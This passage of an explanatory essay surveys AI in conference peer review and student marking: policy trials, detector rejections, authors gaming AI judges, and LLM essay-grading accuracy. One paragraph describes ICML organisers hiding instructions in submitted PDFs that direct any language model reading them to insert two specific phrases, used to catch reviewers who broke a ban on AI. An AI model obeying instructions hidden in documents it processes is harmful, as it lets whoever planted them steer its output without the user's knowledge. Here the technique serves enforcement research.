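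Although the AI reviews included no score, senior committee members could use them when choosing which papers to reject at the end of the first phase. Only authors whose papers survived that phase could reply to the AI review, so a mistaken criticism could have contributed to a paper's rejection before its authors had a chance to correct it. If one committee member per paper had changed their evaluation at the rate found in the survey, about 3,200 papers would have been affected. The real number could be higher or lower, since respondents were volunteers and people don't always notice what has influenced them.

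The bioinformatician Heng Li thinks surveys like this one miss the main burden of AI reviews, which is the work of answering them. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), he points out that journals normally require authors to answer every comment, and he has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. AAAI did not require authors to answer the AI review. Li searched for studies of AI reviews in an ordinary review cycle, where authors must reply, and found none. He is less worried about AI reviews as an optional second opinion.

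### Rejecting papers with an AI-text detector

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results, let software come much closer to deciding. The track's rules allowed AI for copy-editing and similar small changes, but required people to write the paper itself. The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages and reports what share of them it classifies as AI-written. The software estimated whether AI had written a paper, not whether the paper was good. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains the chairs' decisions.

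Of 969 submissions, the chairs rejected 178 without review and without an ordinary right of appeal:

- 77 had a Pangram score of at least 90%, which was enough by itself.
- 79 had a score of at least 80%, combined with a warning sign about the authors, such as another rejected paper.
- 22 had a score of at least 50%, and their authors had either declared that they used no AI or declared nothing.

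The chairs asked the authors of another 123 papers, with scores between 80% and 90%, for evidence that they had followed the rules.

The chairs tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, written before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or higher. To avoid flagging a long passage because of a few AI-written sentences, they shortened the passages it checked from about 300 words to about 100. This reduced the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten human-written passages in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the passages with permitted edits.

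The 2022 papers are good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes untouched human prose for AI prose. But the chairs needed it to distinguish permitted editing from forbidden writing, and they had only ten passages to test that. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of such passages, it would flag none of the ten about one time in twenty. A single false alarm would not have been enough to reject a paper, because at least half of its passages, and usually 80% or more, had to look AI-written. However, if an author edits a whole paper with the same tool, Pangram may well make the same mistake on many passages.

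Critics of AI-text detectors can point to a test of five detectors on 50,156 peer reviews, cited in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The detectors frequently classified reviews as AI-written when a person had written them and a model had only polished them. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce hundreds of wrongful accusations at a large conference. The test used reviews, which are much shorter than papers, so its error rates may not apply to the position-paper track.

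A more basic objection is that a text's origin tells us little about its merit. The chairs concede that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly often look the same as authors who broke the rules. They argue that reviewers should not have to tell them apart, so authors who rely heavily on AI should keep records. The 123 authors asked for evidence had to supply an online version history showing the paper before and after its AI edits. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence, which would matter to someone who wrote offline and kept no drafts. But they invited authors to submit evidence only where the case against them was weaker, so an innocent author among the 178 had no ordinary way to prove their innocence.

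### The line between assistance and judgment

CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, plans a smaller role for AI at its 2027 meeting. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that check whether a submission is complete, match papers to reviewers, and support people who are considering a desk rejection (turning a paper away before full review). The organisers also list a fourth tool, an AI report that assesses a paper against a rubric, but they are not using it for 2027.

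The rubric report would come closest to judging the paper itself. Cox and colleagues worry that AI could disadvantage qualitative, critical or design-led work because it often lacks a conventional structure. A fixed rubric would make that risk worse, which is a good reason to leave it out. They also argue that a "human in the loop" protects authors only if it is clear what the AI produces, who sees it, and what happens when the human and the AI disagree. But they also note that human reviewers have let through papers citing publications that apparently don't exist, a narrow problem of the kind software can catch.

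CHI controls its own tools, but controlling what reviewers do on their own computers is much harder. ICML 2026 tried two policies. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors.

Kim and colleagues tested the policies in a randomized experiment. Authors had agreed to the permissive policy for 16,877 papers, and the organisers randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban, which had an average score of 3.31 out of 6, and 26.5% of the others, which averaged 3.32. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. Some papers under that policy also had reviewers who were under the ban, which could have diluted the difference. But scores were also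 almost identical when the team compared reviewers of the same paper who had been randomly assigned to different policies.

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a language model, compared with 22.5% of those under the ban. The policy therefore changed how many reviewers used AI but not average outcomes, though, as in the ICLR trial, effects on individual papers could have cancelled out.

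An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025), concluded instead that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. The ICLR reviewers chose whether to use AI, so the ICML experiment is better evidence about the effect of a policy. But that experiment can't show what happens when a reviewer leaves the whole review to a model, because both of its policies forbade that.

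Forbidden use was common under both policies. Besides the 22.5% who broke the ban, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it did not allow. Some blamed their workload, and others were unsure what was allowed. The true rates could be higher, because the survey left out reviewers whom the conference had already caught breaking the ban, and some respondents may not have admitted forbidden use.

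To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each PDF for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its output. They drew the phrases at random from about 170,000, so the chance of even one false accusation across roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. This is much firmer evidence than a detector's rating of someone's prose. The method flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offending reviewers.

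The trap shows only that a reviewer gave the paper to a model. That was enough to prove a breach of the ban, but the permissive policy allowed it, so to enforce that policy the organisers would have needed to know what the reviewer asked. Under that policy, a reviewer could ask a model to explain an experiment but not to find its weaknesses, even though a good explanation might reveal that the experiment tested only one small dataset. A rule that separates assistance from judgment in this way depends mostly on reviewers' honesty. It may still be useful as a norm, and a ban has purposes besides protecting scores. Authors insisted on a ban for 29.4% of the papers. But a venue can enforce this separation more easily in a tool it runs itself, because it can decide what the tool may produce.

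### A diagnosis that authors answer first

Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, propose such a tool in the journal *Management Science*. They argue that reviewers already use AI privately, so a journal can't see how it affects their reports. Under their plan, the journal would run its own AI on every submission as soon as it arrives. The AI would write a structured critique but could not recommend acceptance or rejection. The authors could then withdraw the paper or write a response, but not revise it at this stage. Human reviewers would receive the paper, the critique and any response.

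The order matters because authors could correct the AI's mistakes before the critique influenced anyone with power over the paper. AAAI's first phase did not allow this. This order would also impose the burden that Li describes, unless the journal kept the critique short. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) tried a similar division of labour, in which ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique without a rating, and people then assessed the critique and rated the paper. The trial covered only one ICLR paper, so it shows that the procedure can work but not that it produces better ratings.

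Bhargava and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask when their plan would make decisions more accurate. Each reviewer's final assessment is a mixture of their own view and the AI's, with a weight *w* on the AI. If the editor averages the assessments of *m* reviewers, then

error variance = *w*² × *A* + (1 − *w*)² × *B* / *m*

where *A* is the error variance of the AI's assessment and *B* is that of one reviewer's own view. A lower variance means a more accurate estimate of the paper's quality. Adding reviewers shrinks only the human part of the error, because all of them read the same AI critique and share its mistakes.

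In the paper's example, three reviewers without AI give an error variance of 0.476. If the journal drops one reviewer and divides the same total time between the other two, who each give the AI a weight of one fifth, the variance falls slightly, to 0.463, even though the AI's assessment is less accurate than a single reviewer's. The improvement comes from adding the AI. By the same formula, keeping all three reviewers and adding the AI would lower the variance to 0.385, so a journal that drops a reviewer gives up most of the gain in accuracy to avoid having to find a third reviewer.

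In the model, the AI is neither too generous nor too harsh on average, which is doubtful given how many papers some AI reviewers would accept. The result also depends heavily on the weight. If the two reviewers gave the AI half the weight instead of a fifth, the variance would rise to 0.65, which is worse than having no AI. Forbidding the AI to make a recommendation should help keep the weight down, but a reviewer can easily infer a verdict from a list of serious flaws. The weight is an assumption in the model, so a journal that adopted the plan would have to measure how much its reviewers follow the AI.

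## What happens when people can revise against the system that judges them?

Most tests of AI verdicts use papers written for human reviewers. Once an AI system decides which papers pass, authors have a reason to write for that system instead. If it also comments on drafts, authors can use the comments to learn what it rewards as well as what is wrong with their papers. As they learn more about its preferences, its later verdicts become a less reliable measure of the work.

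### Why a known rule invites gaming

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict applicants' success. But once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody will read, and the prediction stops working.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and the Contestant, having seen it, can change whatever the rule measures, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant gains by turning a rejection into an acceptance if the change costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly based on what they were like before any change.

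In a simple case, the Jury can raise its threshold. Suppose a school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and every family would pay slightly more than the price of 50 books for a place. The school should require 150 books. Families with 100 books will buy another 50, and families with 99 will give up. The school admits the children it wanted, but some of their parents had to waste money to get them in.

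This works because every family pays the same price for a book. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method or expects to find one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

Buying unread books only games the rule, but people can also respond to a rule by getting better at what it is meant to measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can encourage that. In their main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the web, and the teacher sees only the two marks. Suppose an hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds three to the homework mark, and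 an hour of study adds two to each. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If both marks count equally, the student does best by studying, because an hour of study adds two points to the average, while an hour of cheating or copying adds one and a half.

The teacher can get the student to spend all her time studying if

(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect) + (study's effect on the homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1

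Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3, so the student would need 80 minutes of cheating and copying to replace an hour of study without losing marks. If she could do it in less than an hour, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks would make her study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that whenever any such scheme can produce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

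### Ten hours before a deadline

Suppose an author has ten hours left to improve a paper. Each hour of new experiments raises its score by 0.1 points under any judge. Each hour of rewording raises the score by 0.3 points if an AI decides whether to accept the paper, but by only 0.05 if an expert decides.

| Use of the ten hours | Gain under the machine gate | Gain under the expert |
|---|---|---|
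| New experiments | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewording | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The author should spend all ten hours on rewording if the machine decides, and on experiments if the expert does. If she needs one more point to pass the machine's review, rewording would take three hours and twenty minutes, while experiments would take all ten hours.

A conference could also combine the two scores, giving the machine's a weight of *w* and the expert's a weight of 1 − *w*. Rewording would then earn 0.05 + 0.25*w* points an hour, which exceeds the 0.1 points from experiments when *w* is above a fifth. The expert's score would therefore need at least four fifths of the weight to keep the author from preferring to reword.

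These numbers are invented, and real gains would shrink as the author ran out of sentences to improve. The example also assumes she knows what each judge rewards. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who don't fully understand the rule that judges them. An author who had never used the machine gate might guess that it rewards experiments, and run some. A few rounds of feedback would show her that rewording helps three times as much. Feedback from the gate can therefore draw effort away from the science even if every comment is correct.

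### Giving the score less weight

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) suggests relying less on a score that people can manipulate. In their model, people game a score more when it matters more, and some are better at gaming than others. These differences in skill distort the ranking. If everyone gamed equally well, all scores would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. Employers face this problem when some applicants use AI to write their cover letters and others don't.

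Call the weight on the score β. In the paper's worked example, quality and gaming skill vary equally and have nothing to do with each other, which gives

average squared error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from underweighting real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming. A decider who expects no gaming sets the weight β to 1 and gets an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. A decider who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data can settle at 0.68, where the error is 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Most of the reduction in error in this example comes from allowing for gaming at all.

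The best weight, 0.59, is hard to keep to. People game the score less at that weight, so it becomes more informative, and the data then seem to justify a weight of 0.74. If the decider raises the weight, gaming increases again, so Frankel and Kartik advise committing to the lower weight in advance.

Repeated adjustment may also never settle. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), a standard rule had an error of 3,961 once people manipulated the data. Retraining it on the latest data cut the error to 626, but the next two retrainings raised it to 4,332 and then cut it to 619. Each time the rule stopped relying on one heavily gamed measure, people stopped gaming it, so the next version relied on it again. A conference that adjusted its AI screening every year could repeat this cycle.

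Frankel and Kartik assume that manipulation has no value in itself. But if authors raise their scores partly by running better experiments, giving the scores less weight discourages better experiments too.

### Thirty papers revised by AI

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested repeated revision on 30 ICLR submissions, 25 that the conference had rejected and five borderline papers it had accepted. In each of five rounds, an AI system could edit the paper's code, run new experiments and rewrite the text. An AI reviewer then scored the new version without seeing earlier ones, and its comments guided the next round. In the main condition, the conference's human reviews guided the first round.

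Stanford Reviewer, an AI reviewer from outside the project, also scored every version in this condition, but the revising system never saw its output.

| | Mean score before | Mean score at best revision | Gain | Papers scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer that guided the revision | 5.37 | 6.53 | 1.16 | 12, rising to 30 |
| Stanford Reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 0.65 | 3, rising to 19 |

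Stanford Reviewer was a held-out judge, meaning it had no influence on the revisions it scored. Its scores rose, so at least part of the gain did not come from exploiting quirks of the reviewer that guided the revisions.

The rest of the gain may be overfitting, where changes suit the guiding reviewer's particular criteria without improving the paper. But the gap between 1.16 and 0.65 could have other explanations. Stanford Reviewer may use a narrower range of scores, so the same improvement adds fewer points. It may also give less weight to the system's improvements, such as extra comparisons with other methods.

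Both gains are probably too high, because they use each paper's best-scoring revision instead of its last. The highest of five noisy scores will usually beat a single starting score even if the paper hasn't changed. The guiding reviewer's scores for ten randomly chosen papers, listed by Vats and colleagues, averaged 5.3 before revision, 6.6 at their best and 5.8 in the final round.

Vats and colleagues also had the system revise papers using a fixed instruction to criticise its own work, without the guiding reviewer's comments. The scores that reviewer gave rose much less than when the system used its comments. This suggests the comments helped, but the team did not have Stanford Reviewer score these papers. An outside judge might have scored the two approaches more similarly.

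Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved. That is probably true of many of them, because the system ran new experiments instead of just rewording the text. By their count, it resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. The guiding reviewer repeatedly objected that some ideas were not new, and when the team checked the earlier work the reviewer cited, they found the objections valid.

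Stanford Reviewer's scores still can't prove the improvement. In the team's tests, the system matched the conference's decision on only 71.1% of papers. AI reviewers also agree with each other more than human reviewers do, so a change that raises one AI's score for a bad reason may well raise another's. A blind comparison by experts would be a better check.

Whatever their cause, the results are a problem for using AI scores as a gate. Suppose a conference accepted every paper that the guiding reviewer scored at 6 or above, and let authors see the scores of their drafts. Before revision, 12 of the 30 papers would have passed. After revision, all 30 could pass if their authors submitted the best version, even though 16 of the 18 weaknesses in the ideas remained. The whole process took about nine hours of computing and cost about $65 per paper.

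### When only the wording changes

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested a narrower kind of revision. Over ten rounds, an AI model reviewed 984 papers on language processing and made only superficial edits in response. The model's scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. When it rescored the unedited papers, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%, so much of the apparent improvement was noise.

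The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected. Of these, 42% scored higher after editing and 19% scored lower. If AI decides which papers are accepted, these are the most important ones to judge correctly. However, no human or other AI model scored the edited papers, so some of them may really have become easier to follow.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an AI system revise low-scoring papers in response to AI reviews. Scores rose under all three AI reviewers they tested, by about 0.3 points on average for papers by human authors. For 22 papers, two people then checked whether the revision had addressed the criticisms that appeared in reviews of the original but not of the revision. They set aside 56 criticisms that no rewriting could fix, such as requests for new experiments. The revisions had actually addressed 81 of the other 174.

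The remaining 93 criticisms disappeared even though the revision hadn't fixed the problem. Some would probably have disappeared without any revision, since AI reviews vary from one run to the next. But an author who saw a criticism disappear would naturally think she had fixed the problem, and she would usually be wrong. Revising until the comments stop is therefore a poor way to use feedback, even if the AI plays no part in the decision.

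Li and colleagues also found that papers about the failures and risks of AI models kept getting low scores even after repeated revision. They scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers that proposed new methods and had received the same ratings from human reviewers. An author who can't close that gap by revising may decide to study something else, and comparing drafts wouldn't show this.

At ICAIS 2025, AI reviews informed both revision and selection. Pan and colleagues report that papers there generally got higher AI scores after revision, and they treat this as a sign of improvement. They may be right, but AI scores alone can't show whether the authors improved their papers or learned what AI reviewers like.

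### Aren't human reviewers swayed by presentation too?

Clearer writing helps everyone who reads the paper later, and it can expose a flaw that muddled prose had hidden. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which AI scores rose while the science stayed the same, but they accept that many revisions that raise an AI's score are ordinary improvements. Human reviewers are inconsistent too. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, the scores that different people gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

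The ten-hour example assumes that rewording sways the expert less than the machine. If rewording raised the expert's score by 0.15 points an hour, the author would do best to reword under either judge. None of these revision studies had human reviewers score the same paper before and after AI-guided polishing, so the true figure for experts is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that people and AI systems are misled by different things. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs of papers in which AI reviewers had most strongly preferred an AI-written paper to a human-written one on the same topic. People who didn't know who had written the papers chose the human-written one in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Selecting the most lopsided pairs exaggerates the disagreement. The AI reviewers' preference is still worrying, because the AI-written papers reported results that a model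 had predicted instead of results from experiments.

The more important difference is that an author can practise more easily on an AI judge than on human reviewers. She can't ask next year's reviewers to read forty drafts, she doesn't know who they will be, and a phrase that pleases one may annoy another. An AI judge applies the same preferences to every submission, and if she has access to it, she can test forty drafts overnight.

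### Separating the adviser from the judge

Keeping feedback private, as Google's Paper Assistant Tool did, spares authors from having early mistakes held against them, but it doesn't prevent gaming if the same model later makes the decision.

A better rule is that the system advising authors should not also judge their work. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a different judge discourages gaming if real improvements raise both systems' scores and tricks raise only the adviser's. Another AI model meets this condition only partly, because AI models share preferences, and a human expert probably meets it better.

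Separating the adviser from the judge makes the advice worse, because the adviser doesn't know what the conference wants. The conference can reduce this problem by publishing written standards, which any adviser can use, without giving authors access to the model that applies them. Keeping the standards secret would be a mistake. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from its decisions, and Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. The conference also can't separate the roles if the judge is a public chatbot with a simple instruction, because any author can ask the same chatbot for advice.

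Limiting how many drafts authors can submit for feedback makes it harder to pick a lucky score. The ten papers that Vats and colleagues list averaged 5.0 after one revision and 6.6 for the best of five. But a strict limit also cuts off useful advice, and some repairs take several rounds. Giving comments without scores, as the Paper Assistant Tool did, is probably a better compromise. Authors can still watch which criticisms disappear, but they learn less from that than from a score.

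Checks on substance work differently, by changing which activities raise a paper's score most. In the ten-hour example, if rewording gained less than 0.1 points an hour at the machine gate, the author would go back to running experiments even with no expert involved. Examining the evidence behind a paper as well as its text can help move the incentive in that direction. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which access to code, logs and records of each step raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. This approach suits computational work better than a theoretical argument or a set of interviews, and someone has to prepare the material and check it.

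A conference does not need to check every paper this thoroughly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes the risk of an audit as another way to discourage gaming. If a conference audited one paper in ten at random and always caught invented results, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the benefit of getting away with it. Such audits could deter fraud but would do little about polishing, because describing a weak experiment well breaks no rule.

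## How well does AI comment on students' work, and how well does it mark exams?

Correcting a false proof helps other researchers, whoever found the mistake, but hardly anyone will rely on a first-year economics essay. A teacher sets the essay so that the student learns by writing it, so feedback should be judged by what the student can do afterwards, not only by whether the second draft is better. Exam marks are for people outside the classroom, such as universities and employers, who want to know what the student can do. Marking becomes a gatekeeping judgment when a place or a qualification depends on the result.

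### Better drafts in an economics course

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an economics course at the University of Michigan. The system it tested, FeedbackWriter, suggests comments to the teaching assistants. For each item in the marking scheme, the language model GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences in the essay, judges whether the student has met the item and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can adopt, edit or dismiss the draft. The comment box starts empty, so students see only what the teaching assistant chooses to put there.

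The model had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. When students confused a fall in demand with a fall in the quantity demanded, one assistant working without AI wrote out the correct statement. Another, with AI help, asked the student to explain the difference and suggested drawing a graph.

The trial covered 1,366 essays, with each student writing and revising two. The researchers randomly assigned each teaching assistant's section to AI-assisted or ordinary feedback for the first essay, then swapped the conditions for the second. Revisions scored about five percentage points higher after AI-assisted feedback, adjusting for the quality of the first draft, which is roughly two more items met in the marking scheme.

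Lu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.50, but the five-point gain is only about 0.3 of the standard deviation of the final scores (17 points). The 0.50 presumably compares the gain with the smaller variation left after adjusting for first drafts and other differences, so it looks larger than it would in a study that used the ordinary spread of scores.

Part of the benefit may have come from students getting more comments. Assistants with AI help sent about 11 comments on the first draft of the first essay, while those without it sent about 7. For the second essay, the numbers were about 15 and 7.5. The AI help didn't save the assistants any time. They overrode 11.3% of the model's judgments, so they were evidently reading them. They made most of these corrections on the first essay, and Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a clearer marking scheme for the second. Assistants with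 AI help also gave more consistent scores, which could mean that they marked better or only that they relied on the same suggestions.

The main weakness of the trial is that GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. Some of the gain may therefore be overfitting to how GPT-4o applies the marking scheme, as with the AI reviewer that guided Vats and colleagues' revisions. An expert who checked 60 of the economics essays agreed with 84.6% of the model's judgments, so the scores are roughly right overall. But 60 essays are too few to measure a five-point difference, and the check can't rule out errors that favoured one group.

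*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, from 2024, in which Meyer and colleagues studied 459 tenth-grade pupils who were learning English. Some revised an essay using comments from GPT-3.5, while the others were only told to revise. The comments improved the revisions (effect size 0.19). Lu and colleagues found a gain over feedback from trained people, which is a harder comparison than no feedback. They also used a better model, a detailed marking scheme and assistants who vetted every comment, and their trial can't show how much each contributed.

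In a study by Chen and colleagues, nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model commented on short answers in a programming course, and three researchers rated the comments. The model did better than the assistants on average, although one assistant often wrote the best comment. When a language model did the rating, it scored its own comments higher than the researchers had.

Asking a model to mark an essay as well as comment on it may make the comments worse. In a test by Stahl and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues review, people preferred a model's comments on school essays when it wasn't also scoring them. The model was small and is now old, and the raters saw only 24 texts. Still, the result gives teachers a reason to ask only for comments on a draft.

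### Does the student learn anything?

After handing in their revisions, students in Lu and colleagues' study could take a test on the same economics material for extra credit. Those who had received AI-assisted feedback averaged 59% and the others 56%, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

One of those adjustments is questionable because it allowed for the quality of the final draft, which the AI suggestions had improved. The analysis could therefore hide learning that came from writing a better draft. It can't have hidden much, though, because in the same analysis each extra point on the draft went with 0.09 extra points on the test. A five-point improvement in the draft would go with less than half a point on the test. Lu and colleagues think the students had too little practice, since each idea came up only about once in an essay.

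Other trials give a similar picture, with an exception:

- Meyer and colleagues' pupils wrote a second essay on a new topic. Those who had received comments on the first did slightly better (an effect size of 0.13), but this could be due to chance. It is also too close to the 0.19 for revisions to show that the benefit faded.
- Zhou and colleagues gave programming students AI explanations of error messages in the first half of each module. The students solved problems more successfully and got stuck less often, but nearly all of the advantage disappeared in the second half, when they had to work without the explanations.
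- Kinder and colleagues gave trainee teachers either AI comments on their own reasoning about a classroom case or a standard explanation written by an expert. On a new case, those who had received AI comments justified their decisions slightly better, according to raters who didn't know which group they were in. Their decisions were no more accurate.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practise mathematics with their usual materials, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that was given the correct solutions and told to offer hints. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI, and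 those who had used the hint version scored about the same.

The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice produced no measurable gain in the exam. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so surveys that ask students whether AI feedback helped them could easily miss this kind of harm.

In a university trial, access to an AI tutor also lowered final grades, by 0.37 standard deviations. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Unlike comments on a finished draft, a tutor can be consulted before students have tried anything themselves, so the result is a warning about AI help in general but only indirect evidence about feedback.

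Good evidence is still scarce. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, Education Week (November 2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. If AI rewrites a paragraph of a student's economics essay, her next draft might improve its score by more than if AI asks her what kind of substitutes two products are, but the question leaves her some economics to do.

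### How a machine learns to mark

Automated essay scoring is decades older than chatbots. In the classic method, human examiners mark a set of answers, and a program measures features of each one, such as its length, vocabulary and number of errors. The program then finds the weights that best reproduce the examiners' marks:

predicted mark = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × length + *w*₂ × vocabulary + *w*₃ × errors + …

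Developers test the formula on marked answers left out of its training, then use it to mark new ones. Newer systems replace the formula with a neural network that learns its own features, or with a language model trained further on marked essays. A teacher can also ask a general chatbot for a mark.

Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, points out that experts can fully explain a mark only in the classic method, where they can see each feature and its weight. All the trained systems can copy biases in the human marks they learn from. A chatbot that has been given no marked answers avoids that risk, but it may have picked up other biases from its general training.

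Researchers usually judge these systems by their agreement with human markers, using a version of Cohen's kappa called quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It treats large disagreements as much worse than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the marks ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

As with ordinary kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A marking system can be accurate on average and still make serious errors on unusual answers. Suppose it marks 10,000 answers, of which 9,500 are of a familiar kind and 500 are unusual. If it is right on 90% of the familiar answers and only 40% of the unusual ones, its overall accuracy is 87.5%, but 300 of the unusual answers get the wrong mark. A trained system also has the fewest examples of unusual answers to learn from, and a program that measures mainly vocabulary and sentence structure may not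 distinguish an original argument from a muddled one.

### Three language models and 761 assignments

The best recent test of chatbots as markers is *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that three British universities had already marked. The models saw no marked examples. The researchers chose each model's instructions using a fifth of the assignments and measured agreement on the rest. The table gives the best result at each university from any model or combination of models.

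| University | Assignments in the test | Best QWK | Best share placed in the right degree class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.62 | 63% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.42 | 57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.35 | 37% |

No model was best everywhere. The models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge even on assignments in the same degree class, so the difference was mostly not due to the mix of strong and weak students at each university. The human marks at Manchester Metropolitan may be less consistent, or the assignments may be harder to judge. Corsi and colleagues couldn't tell because they had only one final human mark for each assignment.

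All three models marked too close to the middle. On average, they gave nearly 12 points too many to assignments that humans had marked below 50, and about 12 points too few to first-class work (70 or above). When human marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only two and a half to three.

Some of this would happen with human markers too. An assignment with a very low mark has often been marked harshly, so a second person would tend to mark it higher. In older studies of British psychology degrees, the correlation between two human markers' marks on compulsory courses ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If both markers used the same range of marks, assignments that one marked ten points apart would, on average, get marks about five to nine points apart from the other. The models narrowed the gap far more than that.

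The usual remedies didn't work well. None of the models improved when told to avoid bunching their marks. Giving them the university's full marking criteria didn't help either, and made Gemini much less accurate. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) similarly found that short prompts generally worked better than long ones when models scored several aspects of an essay separately. Stretching the machine marks to match the spread of the human ones also enlarged the errors on individual assignments.

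Using three models did not solve the problem either. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. When the researchers repeated the marking, each model gave almost the same marks. A university that checked only whether the models agreed with themselves and with each other would therefore have judged them reliable despite their shared errors.

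Bunching marks toward the middle does more harm in an exam than in feedback. A student with a first-class draft loses little if a chatbot privately calls it good instead of excellent, but she misses out on a first if the chatbot makes the same error in her final mark.

### When errors fall on particular groups

Training a model on human marks can greatly improve its agreement with human markers. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, trained an open model on 480 marked essays and tested it on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The test essays answered different questions from those used in training. The model put 77.8% of them in the correct one of three bands, while putting every essay in the middle band would have been correct for 54.3%. Its QWK was 0.70. Three broad bands are easier to match than percentage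 marks, so this doesn't show that the model would beat the chatbots in the British test.

Gayed also found that, within each band, the model gave higher scores to essays by native speakers of European languages than to those by native speakers of East Asian languages. This looks like bias, since the human examiners had put the essays in the same band.

But the bands are wide, with the middle one covering scores from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5. German speakers did much better than Japanese speakers overall, with 61% of their essays in the top band compared with 17%, so the German speakers' essays in the middle band were probably closer to 3.5 on average. The model may have been detecting a real difference that the bands hide. The original scores would help settle this, but the public dataset doesn't include them.

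Williamson cites a study in which GPT-4o predicted writers' ethnicity better than it predicted their essays' scores. A model can therefore pick up clues about a writer even if nobody tells it who wrote the essay, though that alone doesn't prove it uses them in marking.

The strongest evidence for machine marking comes from French language certificates. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), automated systems beat human raters on every measure and showed no bias by gender, first language or task. However, the bias check used essays on which the human raters largely agreed. Any unfairness might be easier to find in disputed essays, where the human raters seemed to use information that the systems missed.

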